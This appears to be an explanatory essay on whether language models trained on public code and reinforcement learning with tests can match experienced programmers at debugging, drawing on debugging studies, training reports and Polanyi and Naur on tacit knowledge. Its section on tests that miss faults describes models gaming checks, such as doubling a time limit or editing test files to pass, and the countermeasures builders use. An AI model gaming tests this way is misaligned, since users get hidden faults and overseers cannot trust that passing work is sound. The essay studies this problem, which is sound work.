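# Can language models trained on public code replace the debugging knowledge of experienced programmers?

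## Debugging knowledge and how coding models are trained

Debugging means finding why a program misbehaves, fixing the cause and checking the fix. It follows testing, which reveals that a fault exists. Identifying which line or component is wrong is called fault localization. When a system that is already serving users fails, engineers use the term root cause analysis for the search for the component or change that started the failure.

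Most software engineers learned all this without a course in it, from years of failures, their own and other people's. Open-source code, its change history, bug reports, questions and answers on programming sites, and published accounts of outages make up a public record of many of these failures and how people fixed them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train on that record, and programmers now ask them to fix bugs. How far such a model can replace an experienced programmer depends on what debugging knowledge consists of and what the model learns in training.

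### From failure to repair

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's web service answers within a fraction of a second all day. Every night, shortly after two, requests begin to time out, meaning the service takes so long to answer that the customer's browser stops waiting. By half past two, everything works again.

*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) divides debugging into four steps. The developer first reproduces the bug by making the failure happen again under observation, which here means staying up until two or replaying the night's requests against a copy of the service. Next, the developer builds a mental model of how the relevant part of the system behaves and what might be going wrong, and revises it with evidence from logs, code and experiments until it seems solid enough to act on. The developer then fixes the bug,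 and finally validates the fix by trying to bring the failure back and checking whether the change is sound in design and safe to release.

Across the 17 debugging tasks that Li and Coblenz observed, reproducing the bug took 12% of the time on average, building the mental model 57%, writing the fix 13% and validation 18%. In nine of the tasks, a developer tried a fix and then went back to working out what was wrong. One task, a deadlock in operating-system code (two parts of a program each waiting for the other), had no fix step because the developer found, after nearly two and a half hours, that the newest version already contained the repair. On these figures, a machine that is good only at writing fixes would take over about an eighth of the debugging work.

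### What a programmer has to know

The nightly timeouts call for knowledge of three kinds, and a programmer picks them up in different places.

General debugging methods apply to any program. A failure that recurs on a schedule probably has a scheduled cause. If a program regularly fails around two o'clock, a methodical programmer lists what else starts around then, compares logs from minutes with and without the failure, and changes one thing at a time.

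Knowledge of a technology concerns a tool or component that many systems use. For example, web services commonly keep a fixed number of open database connections, called a "connection pool", and assign one to each request. When other work is using all the connections, new requests queue and time out, even though the database's processor may be half idle and the code that handles the requests contains no error. A programmer who has seen this problem before checks the number of free connections within minutes, while one who hasn't may spend days reading the code.

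System-specific knowledge is knowledge of how one particular system behaves and fails, which no product manual covers. In the shop's case, the accounts department's sales report starts at two, and the accountants need the figures by three. The report uses the same connection pool as the shop because someone cancelled the second database two years ago to save money. It has taken ten times as long to run since the company opened in a new country last month.

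Such facts also distinguish a repair from a fix that only hides the fault. Doubling the time limit would stop the alarms but leave customers waiting twice as long. A larger connection pool would work until the report grew again. Giving the report its own connections removes the cause, if the database can carry both loads at once. Finding that out takes either a measurement or a colleague who remembers the last attempt.

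Teachers of programming disagree about how much general method matters in debugging. The blog post *The Ghosts in the Debugging* (2021) quotes an education specialist who thinks debugging is mainly matching what one sees to known patterns, so that people improve at it "by developing more domain knowledge, not by studying debugging". The post, written by someone who has helped other people debug, disagrees. If recognizing patterns is most of the skill, wide reading can teach much of it, and a large model has read more than any person. A model probably needs practice as well if method matters more.

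### What sets experts apart

The classic study, *Expertise in debugging computer programs* (Vessey, 1985), recorded 16 professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane as they thought aloud while debugging a program that printed a sales report. The program was written in the business language COBOL. Vessey made two faulty versions by deleting a single line from each, and eight programmers worked on each version. The deleted line reset a marker to "no" after the report moved on to a new branch or, in the harder version, a new customer. Without that line, the marker stayed at "yes" and the report repeated numbers on rows where it should have left blanks.

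Vessey then sorted the sixteen programmers by how smoothly they had worked, counting how often each one switched activities, rechecked the problem, or jumped to a different part of the material. Making few such changes indicated skill at chunking, the ability to take in a passage of code as one meaningful unit. The eight smoothest workers, whom Vessey called experts, needed 15 minutes 40 seconds on average. The other eight, the novices, needed 28 minutes and included all five programmers who proposed a wrong repair.

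The experts' first ideas about the cause were no more accurate than the novices', and only one person in either group ever stated the right cause as a hypothesis. The most common wrong guess, nine of the nineteen that people voiced, was that the program failed to clear the print line between rows. The printout ruled this out, because its first rows were correct. Experts changed their minds in response to such evidence. They searched breadth-first, keeping several possible causes open while they read, and they related the fault to how the whole program ran. Four of the novices, by contrast, were so sure of an early guess that they either never understood the program's structure or never examined their own correction. Two of those four kept making changes in the hope that one would work and left it to Vessey to accept or reject them.

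Vessey defined expertise by chunking, so the result that experts chunk is true by definition. The study did find that the sorting predicted speed and mistakes far better than managers' ratings of the same people, and that two traits, breadth-first search and a view of the whole system, reproduced the sorting for 15 of the 16. But these traits come from the same recordings as the sorting, and Vessey says the main limitation is that nobody had tried the sorting on other data. The study also covered only one employer, one short program and one type of fault.

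The study also provides little evidence about long experience, which is what most people mean by expertise in debugging. A companion paper, also titled *Expertise in Debugging Computer Programs* (Vessey, 1985), lists how long each programmer had been in the job. None had more than 40 months. The experts averaged about 17 months and the novices about 15, and the fastest programmer had been working professionally for two weeks. The managers had rated people mainly by length of service, and their ratings agreed with Vessey's sorting in ten of sixteen cases, where chance would give eight. The programmers also worked on paper, without a computer, on a program none of them had seen before, so the test left out system-specific knowledge. Vessey chose a simple business task so that knowledge of the subject would not matter either. The test therefore mostly measured general debugging method and fluency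 in COBOL.

Later research looks more at how experts choose among methods. For *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects*, Arab, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 developers and interviewed 16 experts. They say experts are distinguished by their ability to pick the strategy that suits the problem, and they found that the choice changes as a developer learns more about the context of the bug. This ability to choose is harder to write down than a list of strategies.

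Li and Coblenz watched over video call as seven professional programmers debugged code. The programmers had 3 to 15 years' experience, and most worked on their companies' own projects. The study also used recordings of five professionals who livestream their programming. The 17 tasks totaled 11 hours of debugging, in code ranging from small web pages to an operating-system kernel of more than a million lines.

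These developers learned only as much about the code as the fix required, a habit that Li and Coblenz call knowledge avoidance. The developer with the deadlock knew less than 5% of the kernel by their own estimate and made no attempt to learn the rest. They spent 52 minutes finding out which past change had introduced the bug, partly with a tool that repeatedly halves the range of suspect versions, and another 12 minutes looking for earlier fixes. The developers voiced loose suspicions, often several at once, and none of the twelve stated a formal hypothesis of the kind that textbooks recommend. One developer with a form that filled itself in wrongly suspected in turn a conflict between components, a fault in submission, a parser and a connection. This developer did not pursue any of these suspicions immediately, but worked down through the layers of the application in order and traced the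 bug to an operator that copies the fields of one object into another.

Developers got much of what they were missing from other people. One asked a fellow maintainer which part of the code was producing the error, and others read old changes to see who had done what and why. Experience of past failures helped most directly with a packaging error that a junior colleague had failed to fix. The senior developer recognized the message ("I have experienced this before"), blamed mismatched library versions, and found the fix with a web search, all in 12 minutes. The answer was already public, and experience helped the developer know what to search for. By contrast, a developer working on a slow-loading page had no access to the code for its underlying services, which belonged to another team. The developer relied on intuition and trial and error, and the problem was still unsolved when the session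 ended.

Vessey's experts built a picture of the whole program, while the developers Li and Coblenz watched avoided doing so. The size of the code explains most of the difference. A programmer can read a short COBOL listing from start to finish, but would not read a million lines of kernel code to fix one deadlock. Both groups were willing to drop their early guesses.

Li and Coblenz's study also has limitations. Participants needed permission to show their code and had to book a session in advance, which excludes emergencies, when debugging is most expensive. Six of the seven codebases they brought were web applications, and four of the seven people rated their familiarity with the code below 20%, so participants did not always know their own projects well. Streamers have viewers to entertain, and talking aloud may change how people work. Transcripts also miss anything a programmer recognizes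 without saying so. Li and Coblenz left out streams in which AI did most of the debugging, although many programmers now work that way. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group, and beginners may do much of what it describes professionals doing.

### How a coding model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. Companies build a coding model in stages, and each stage could in principle supply a different part of what the programmers described above knew about debugging.

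The first stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and each error shifts its parameters slightly towards a better prediction. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a model whose parameters anyone may download, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 35% of them code. The code data contained about 3.6 trillion distinct tokens, so the model trained on them more than twice on average. Predicting text well requires some grasp of its subject, so the model learns whatever it learns about connection pools from documentation, complaints, answers and repaired code, none of which is labelled "how to debug".

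Model builders also decide how much of the public record to train on. Reflection AI started from 245 billion raw web pages, partly from the public archive Common Crawl and partly from commercial suppliers, and removed duplicates. In its own test, standard quality filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the technical web text it eventually used, so it separated pages on mathematics, code and science from the rest and filtered each group by its own rules. An explanation of an obscure failure can therefore be public for years and still be missing from a given model's training data.

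Many developers then continue training on narrower material. Reflection AI, which calls this stage midtraining, added selected data on software engineering and command-line use. It also extended the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to a million tokens. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, started with a finished model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further on a mixture of mostly code, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

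Fine-tuning comes next and is usually short. The model trains on examples of what its makers want, such as a request paired with a good response, and learns to carry out tasks instead of only continuing text.

The last stage of training is the most like practice. In reinforcement learning on tests, the model attempts programming tasks, automatic tests check the results, and training makes the kinds of attempts that passed more likely. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, on tasks that included mathematics and web search as well as software. Reflection AI reports that Beam's scores were still rising with additional computing power when the run ended. Cursor rewarded concise code and good style as well as passing tests, and penalized habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

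Pretraining on code appears to help a model do better in later reinforcement learning. Cursor gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The better a version was at predicting code after pretraining, the more reward it earned. Three versions of one model are limited evidence, but the result is plausible because a model that has seen more code has better solutions to try. Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it pick more reliably among solutions it could already reach. Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during training, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model reached solutions it couldn't reach before.

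In use, the model works as a coding agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. A program called the harness supplies its data and tools and carries out its actions. Composer 2's harness also lets it search the project and the web, and Cursor trained the model in the same harness that customers use. When a session outgrows the context window, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. Training favours summaries that led to a good result.

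One of Cursor's own test tasks is a fair example of what an agent has to work with. A user complains that a job reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The agent receives this complaint, a code file and logs from the live service, which include unrelated warnings. The code in the file is correct. The fault comes from one version of esbuild, a tool that translates newer JavaScript into an older form. The translated program stores the error from a failed attempt and never clears it, so the job reports that error at the end. Vessey's deleted line caused much the same fault in COBOL, where a value that should have been reset was not. A programmer or a model that knows this pattern might suspect it here, but could not confirm it from the source file. Finding the fault requires knowing that the build tool can introduce one, or thinking to inspect its output.

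A model can acquire general debugging methods and knowledge of technologies through training. It mostly cannot acquire system-specific knowledge this way, unless the system is public or its owner trains a model on private material. A model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in service, so an agent has to learn about the shop's accounts report during the session, from the logs, code and change histories it can access through the harness. That information lasts only as long as the session's text or any notes the harness has been set up to keep.

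### Two senses of replacement

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Several developers in Li and Coblenz's study seem to have drawn on it when they jumped straight to a place in the code and offered little more explanation than "I know".

Language models trained on public code could replace the debugging knowledge of experienced programmers either by copying what experts know or by reaching the same results another way. A model that copies experts would link the two o'clock timeouts to scheduled jobs and connection pools because thousands of people have written about such cases, but it would fall short wherever they wrote nothing down. The second approach resembles that of the two novices in Brisbane, who kept changing the program and left Vessey to judge the results. They were poor debuggers because they had few tries and little idea what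 to try next. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments on a copy of the shop's service, with a reliable check after each, might find the cause by a route no expert would take, and would need the expert's habits much less. It would still be limited by what the harness allows it to see and by whether the check can distinguish a repair from a longer time limit.

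## The view that public code and practice with tests are enough

Some AI researchers expect models to match experienced programmers at debugging by learning from public code and practicing with tests. Public repositories contain more fixed bugs than anyone could see in a career, so a model has many examples to learn from. A model that can run code can also learn by making and correcting its own mistakes, which would matter most where programmers wrote nothing down. Few who argue this way treat debugging as a separate skill. They write about coding agents or AI in general, and some accept only the argument about public code or only the one about practice.

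### The lesson from chess and Go

The general argument for this view is older than coding agents. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern he sees repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and a program that uses general methods and far more computing power overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that AI needs "agents that can discover like we can".

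Vessey's experts kept several possible causes in mind while they read. Sutton's argument implies that a laboratory would repeat the chess researchers' mistake if it wrote this habit into a model as a rule. A model rewarded for finding faults should learn the habit on its own if it helps, or learn a different one if that works better.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply the argument to language models. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He and Sutton write that AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model in coding, mathematics and science. They also warn that a model trained to imitate people may inherit "fallacious methods of thought". Vessey's programmers, for instance, tended to make the same wrong guess, and a model that imitated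 them would learn to make it too.

Their main example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by practicing with the checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### More repairs than a person could read

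On GitHub, the largest host of public code, programmers propose changes as "pull requests". An accepted pull request often links a report of a fault to the code before and after the repair. For *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) copied 4.6 million repositories and combined them with GitHub's public activity from January 2015 to August 2024, which gave them 24 million accepted pull requests. Removing changes made by bots, empty changes and changes that only updated versions left about 11 million.

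A programmer who fixed one bug every working day for 40 years would fix about 10,000. Many of the 11 million pull requests only add features, but if just one in ten fixes a bug, the collection contains about as many fixes as a hundred such programmers would make in their careers.

A model can learn from this material just by predicting it as text. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) tested this in *CWM* on a model with 8 billion parameters. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A repair counts if it passes the project's tests. Adding pull requests to the midtraining data raised the share of problems solved from 14.6% to 18.6%. The best models now score far higher, so the gain is more relevant here than the scores themselves.

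Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They selected pull requests that fixed a reported bug and gave Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the bug report and the full text of the files involved. They added some related files that needed no change, because in earlier trials the model had learned to edit every file it received. The model wrote 16 repairs for each bug. A program scored each repair from 0 to 1 by how closely its text resembled the human repair, or −1 if the format was unusable. Wei and colleagues say that this approach enables models to "autonomously recover a developer's reasoning processes and solutions".

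When the model received the right files and had one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 5.4% to 34.8%. Much of that gain came from learning the format, which the untrained model got right only 12.2% of the time. A fairer comparison is with a copy of the model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on worked examples built from the same pull requests. That copy scored 29.6%, about five points below the model trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning ran for 1,600 rounds of 32 problems, so it used at most 51,200 of the millions of pull requests collected. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn from real repairs, but it does not show whether ten million pull requests are much better than fifty thousand.

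Rewarding a model for resembling the human repair also trains it to copy. A correct repair that looks different receives little reward, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the model from exploring alternatives. The argument from scale therefore depends on how much of programmers' knowledge is recorded.

### Learning from failed attempts

Reinforcement learning on tests depends much less on what programmers wrote down. In its simplest form, it works like this:

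1. Take a repository with a known bug, real or planted, and install it in an isolated container where its code and tests can run.
2. Give the model a description of the bug and let it work as a coding agent until it submits a repair.
3. Start again from the same broken code several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
4. Run tests that the model has not seen on each repair. A repair that passes them all earns 1, and any other earns 0.
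5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the choices made in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

The last step needs a measure of how much better than average an attempt was. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt only with the others at the same bug and calculates its "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

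Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update pushes the model three times as hard towards each success as away from each failure.

The advantages change with the difficulty of the bug. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt's score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the bug.

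That last case is a problem because developers would most like the model to learn from the bugs that no attempt can solve. The FAIR CodeGen Team used groups of eight to train their Code World Model (CWM), and had 5,700 tasks that the model had never solved in at least 32 tries. They added the hidden test to the task description as a hint, which raised the success rate to about 30%, and removed the hints later in training. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. It is small when nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard bugs. Without the division, the two passes above would get +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. A failed repair also lost less reward if it resembled the human one, so the reward did not depend on tests alone.

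The tests give a single result for a whole attempt, so a passing attempt gets credit for its detours and lucky guesses as well as its good decisions. Useful habits appear in passing attempts more often than useless ones, but the difference only shows over a large number of attempts. Laboratories can run that many. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder practised in 20,000 parallel environments.

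Models may learn general methods as well as answers. After SWE-RL training, Wei and colleagues found passages in which the model reconsidered its first assumption about a bug and tried another explanation, though nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. Vessey's experts did the same when the evidence contradicted their assumptions. But these passages are selected examples, and a model can write "but wait" without reasoning any better. The model's score on a mathematics test also rose, from 63.2% to 73.7%. Most of that rise disappears when the grader accepts answers in other formats, because the model then scores 70.9% even before SWE-RL training.

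### Planting bugs

Practice on this scale needs many broken programs with working tests, and public repositories contain fewer of these than their size suggests. Most pull requests don't change the tests in a useful way, and old versions of a project can be hard to install. Researchers have therefore begun to break working code on purpose to create more examples.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted 50,137 bugs in 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. They kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail.

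| Planting method | Share of tries that broke a test | Bugs kept | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model to insert a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| Alter code by rule, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| Combine several planted bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |
| Ask a model to rewrite a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| Ask a model to undo an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |

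When a model rewrites a function from its description, nobody asks it for a bug. The bugs are its honest mistakes.

Yang and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, try to repair a sample of the bugs, and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, on 5,016 of the successful runs. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. It learned by imitating Claude, without reinforcement learning, so part of the gain came from knowledge Claude already had.

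Their comparison of methods for planting bugs is better evidence on whether artificial bugs are good practice. They trained a still smaller model on up to 507 successful runs from each of four methods. The model scored 9.2% after training on undone pull requests, 8.8% on rewritten functions and 8.6% on rule-based alterations, differences well within the margin of error. It scored only 5.7% after training on bugs that a model had inserted on request.

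*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system in which one model both creates and repairs bugs. The model starts with a software project in a container and no instructions. It first works out how to run the tests, breaks the code, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. A program checks that the bug makes passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it. The model then tries to repair the broken code, given the test changes in reverse, which show what the code should do. Failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix, much like those left by a programmer's hasty fix.

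The reward for planting a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. An invalid bug earns −1. A valid bug that every attempt solves, or none does, earns −0.8. Any other valid bug earns 1 − 1.8*s*, so a bug solved in one of eight attempts earns about 0.78, and one solved in six of eight earns −0.35. The formula is meant to encourage bugs that the model can only just solve, but in practice a reward for validity alone worked almost as well.

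Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a copy that practised on issue descriptions and tests that people wrote or selected. This is the best evidence for the idea that a model does not need lessons from people. Wei and colleagues think that agents trained on human material mostly learn to "replay and refine human software development traces", and that self-play could lead to systems that surpass people at understanding and improving software.

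But Wei and colleagues started with an intermediate version of CWM, which the FAIR CodeGen Team had already trained on public code and on successful attempts at real issues. The model also planted bugs best when it drew on each project's change history. When it was only told to introduce a bug, it fell back on trivial one-line changes. Wei and colleagues say that a person who had only a Python interpreter to learn from could master Python but would never learn what real codebases contain. In their experiment, self-play got considerably more out of public code and its history, but still depended on them.

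More recent work relies more heavily on the record of real fixes. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learned to plant bugs from 13,407 such fixes in 688 repositories. In comparisons, bugs from the model's two versions were judged more likely to occur in real development 55.9% and 61.2% of the time, a modest advantage.

Sutton's views offer doubtful support for this position. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator. That objection also applies to practice on a planted bug in a container, which is a very small simulator.

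### Learning what code does when it runs

A programmer looking for Vessey's deleted line could follow the marker's value from row to row and notice where it goes wrong. A model trained only on code has had few examples of such values, because source files don't contain them. The FAIR CodeGen Team arg
ues that mastering code requires knowing "not just what code looks like but what it does when executed".

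The team that built the language model CWM ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. During midtraining, CWM learned to predict these records, known as execution traces, one line at a time. It also trained on 3 million recorded sessions in which other models tried to fix software, 45% of them on planted bugs and the rest on real issues. The team kept the failed sessions so that CWM would learn how a computer responds to bad commands as well as good ones.

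Adding execution traces to the 8-billion-parameter model's training data raised its score at predicting what a short function returns from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding the recorded sessions then raised the SWE-bench score to 22.1%. So learning to follow a program's values had no measurable effect on repair, while examples of whole repair sessions helped somewhat. Traces might still prove a better base for reinforcement learning, which these models did not have.

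Programmers rarely follow a program line by line. They use a debugger, which stops the program at a chosen point and shows the variables there. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) converted the CWM traces into about 115 billion tokens of simulated debugger sessions and fine-tuned CWM on them. The resulting model can predict a program's state several steps ahead without working through each line. It can also work backwards from a given state to suggest inputs that might have produced it, which an ordinary debugger cannot do without first recording a run. It scored 77.9% at predicting what a function returns, compared with 58.1% for CWM without this training.

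Most of the model's remaining errors were in the values of variables, which are usually what a programmer opens a debugger to see. The practice sessions moved through each program at random, so the model couldn't learn where an experienced person would stop and look. Beck and colleagues leave that choice to future coding agents and have not yet tested the model on repairing bugs.

### When the tests miss something

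The most serious objection to practice with tests is that a model is rewarded only for what the tests check. The rules of Go settle who won, and a proof checker settles whether a formal proof is valid, but a test suite covers only the cases someone thought of. If the online shop's only test is that requests at two in the morning don't time out, doubling the time limit passes it. A model trained on that test will learn to double the limit whenever that is easier than finding the sales report.

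The people who build these systems know this, and have responded partly by making cheating harder. In the self-play work, Wei and colleagues restored the original test files before grading, so that the model gained nothing by editing them. They also deleted the change history, where the model might have found the answer.

That does not help when an honest repair passes the tests but is still poor. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on tests alone. The model's pass rate on held-out bugs rose from 36.5% to 55.1%, but when asked to fix programs that were already correct, it left them unchanged only 19.3% of the time, down from 30.6% before training.

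Zhan and colleagues added a second reward for edits that the repair needed. They had the correct code because the bugs were planted. For each fault, they put the model's edit in place of the correct one, ran the tests, and looked for the smallest part of the edit that still worked. The reward was higher when fewer of the changed lines were unnecessary. With both rewards, the pass rate stayed at 55.3%, the average edit shrank from 13.8 lines to 3.0, and the model left 48.0% of correct programs unchanged. The method needs the correct code only during training, and models trained this way also resolved more issues in real repositories, with smaller patches. This is a good reply wherever someone has noticed what the tests miss and can turn it into a score.

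Silver and Sutton propose the more ambitious step of taking rewards from real-world quantities such as cost, error rates and sales, and letting users' satisfaction adjust which of these count. An agent at the shop could earn its reward from how long customers actually wait, so doubling the time limit would gain it nothing. Customers and accountants can say they are unhappy without understanding connection pools.

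Some consequences appear late, though. A larger connection pool would appear to work until the sales report grew again, months after a normal training attempt had ended and been rewarded. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning for years from a single stream of experience, partly so that they can learn from such delayed results. That may well be the right design for a debugger, but such an agent would learn from the shop's own running system, which neither public code nor a test suite contains.

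## Two views of what the public record leaves out

People who doubt that public code and practice with tests are enough usually point out that experienced programmers know things that aren't in any publicly available writing. Some mean that this knowledge can't be written down. Others mean that it could be but hasn't been, or that it has been written down in documents kept inside companies. Both groups call this knowledge "tacit", and the same article often switches between the two meanings.

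If the missing knowledge is merely unavailable, a company can supply it by opening its records to a model or asking its staff. A model would have to acquire knowledge that cannot be put into words some other way, or do without it.

The online shop appears to have both kinds of knowledge. Anyone who knows that the accounts report starts at two and shares the shop's database connections could pass that on in a sentence. But a colleague might glance at a graph of response times and think of connection pools without being able to say why, which looks more like knowledge the colleague can't put into words.

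### Polanyi on knowing and telling

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), sets out the argument step by step.

People who use a skill attend to one thing by relying on others. A cyclist, for example, attends to the road and relies on small movements that keep the bicycle upright. The cyclist can't describe these movements and may have a completely wrong idea of them, but still rides well. Polanyi calls the awareness of the road "focal" and the awareness of the movements "subsidiary". He holds that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, which is why a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

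Recognition has the same structure. The British police had witnesses assemble likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but each picture was still only one clue among others. Medical students can read a disease's symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognize the disease by practising at the bedside with a teacher. On this account, the colleague with the graph relies on many of its small features while attending to the fault they indicate.

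Polanyi anticipated the reply that experts could put all this into words with enough effort. Studies of movement can identify what a cyclist's muscles do, but the cyclist could ride before the study, and someone who learns each movement separately still has to discover how to combine them. Similarly, even good instructions leave a gap that a pupil must bridge by discovering "something we have not been able to tell him".

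Polanyi concludes that all knowledge, not only expert skill, rests on tacit knowing, because even a plain written statement is useless until somebody understands it. By this reasoning, understanding a COBOL manual relies on tacit knowing as much as debugging does. His argument alone therefore doesn't show that debugging is harder for a language model than the many other things models have learned from text.

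### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up while writing a program, and that the program text is secondary.

He called this understanding a "theory", in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well, explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each piece of code corresponds to in the outside world and justify why it is written that way. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs.

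Naur thought the ability to see such resemblances was the main thing no document could convey. He compared it with understanding Newton's mechanics. A student may know that force equals mass times acceleration, but doesn't have the theory until they can see that it applies to both a pendulum and a planet. Naur held that criteria cannot capture this kind of similarity, any more than they can capture the similarity between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines. Adding rules for applying the rules would not help, because those would need rules of their own.

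Naur based this on two cases that he had seen or heard about first-hand. In one, a group that had written a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) helped a second group extend it. The second group had the full annotated code and long written discussions of the design, but still proposed additions that ignored the compiler's existing facilities and would have destroyed its simplicity. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the extended compiler without the first group's advice, its original structure was still visible, but later additions had made that structure ineffective.

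Naur's other case is about debugging. A company sold a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and guidance from the company, but regularly had difficulties that the first group resolved easily.

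Naur concluded from this that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with those who already have the theory. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

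Two cases are weak evidence for so strong a conclusion, and the compiler case can be read in more than one way. The documents discussed at length the facilities that the second group overlooked. Naur would expect the group to miss how that information applied, but a more practised or more patient reader might have seen it. Naur's theory also differs from Polanyi's cycling, because a programmer who has the theory can answer any particular question about the program, and the first group gave its advice in ordinary sentences. Naur thinks nobody can write down in advance the answers to every question that might be asked.

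Some recent writers on coding agents reverse Naur's conclusion. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that a program's theory must live outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code, because agents retain nothing between sessions. Code can also be inspected and tested, unlike a theory in a programmer's head. That is a good reason to want the theory in the code, but it does not show that code can hold it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds instead that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively. However, Naur's second group had plenty of prose and still did not grasp the theory of the program they were given.

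### A build that failed for a familiar reason

Programmers who apply Polanyi and Naur to language models often go on to argue that no bigger model or longer training will supply inexpressible knowledge, because models learn from what people have written and this knowledge never gets written. They support this with cases in which an experienced person sees at once what an agent has missed.

In Thoughtworks' *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler gives the example of an agent trying to fix a failed build in Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The build was using a copy of node_modules, the folder that holds a JavaScript project's libraries, that someone had produced for a different processor architecture. The agent assumed that the build's own architecture settings were wrong and changed them. Böckeler quickly redirected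 it because this was "a typical problem I have come across many times". When another build ran out of memory, an agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build needed so much.

Böckeler diagnosed the problem quickly because of experience, but the diagnosis can be stated in one sentence. Böckeler also describes the problem as typical, so other developers have probably described it in public. The agent probably had some access to this knowledge but didn't connect it with the failure. Li and Coblenz's senior developer was better than a junior colleague at making this kind of connection. The senior developer recognized a packaging error and then found the fix with a web search. Böckeler doesn't claim that agents can never learn this, and says that extra instructions can reduce such mistakes, though not reliably.

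### Context that takes time to collect

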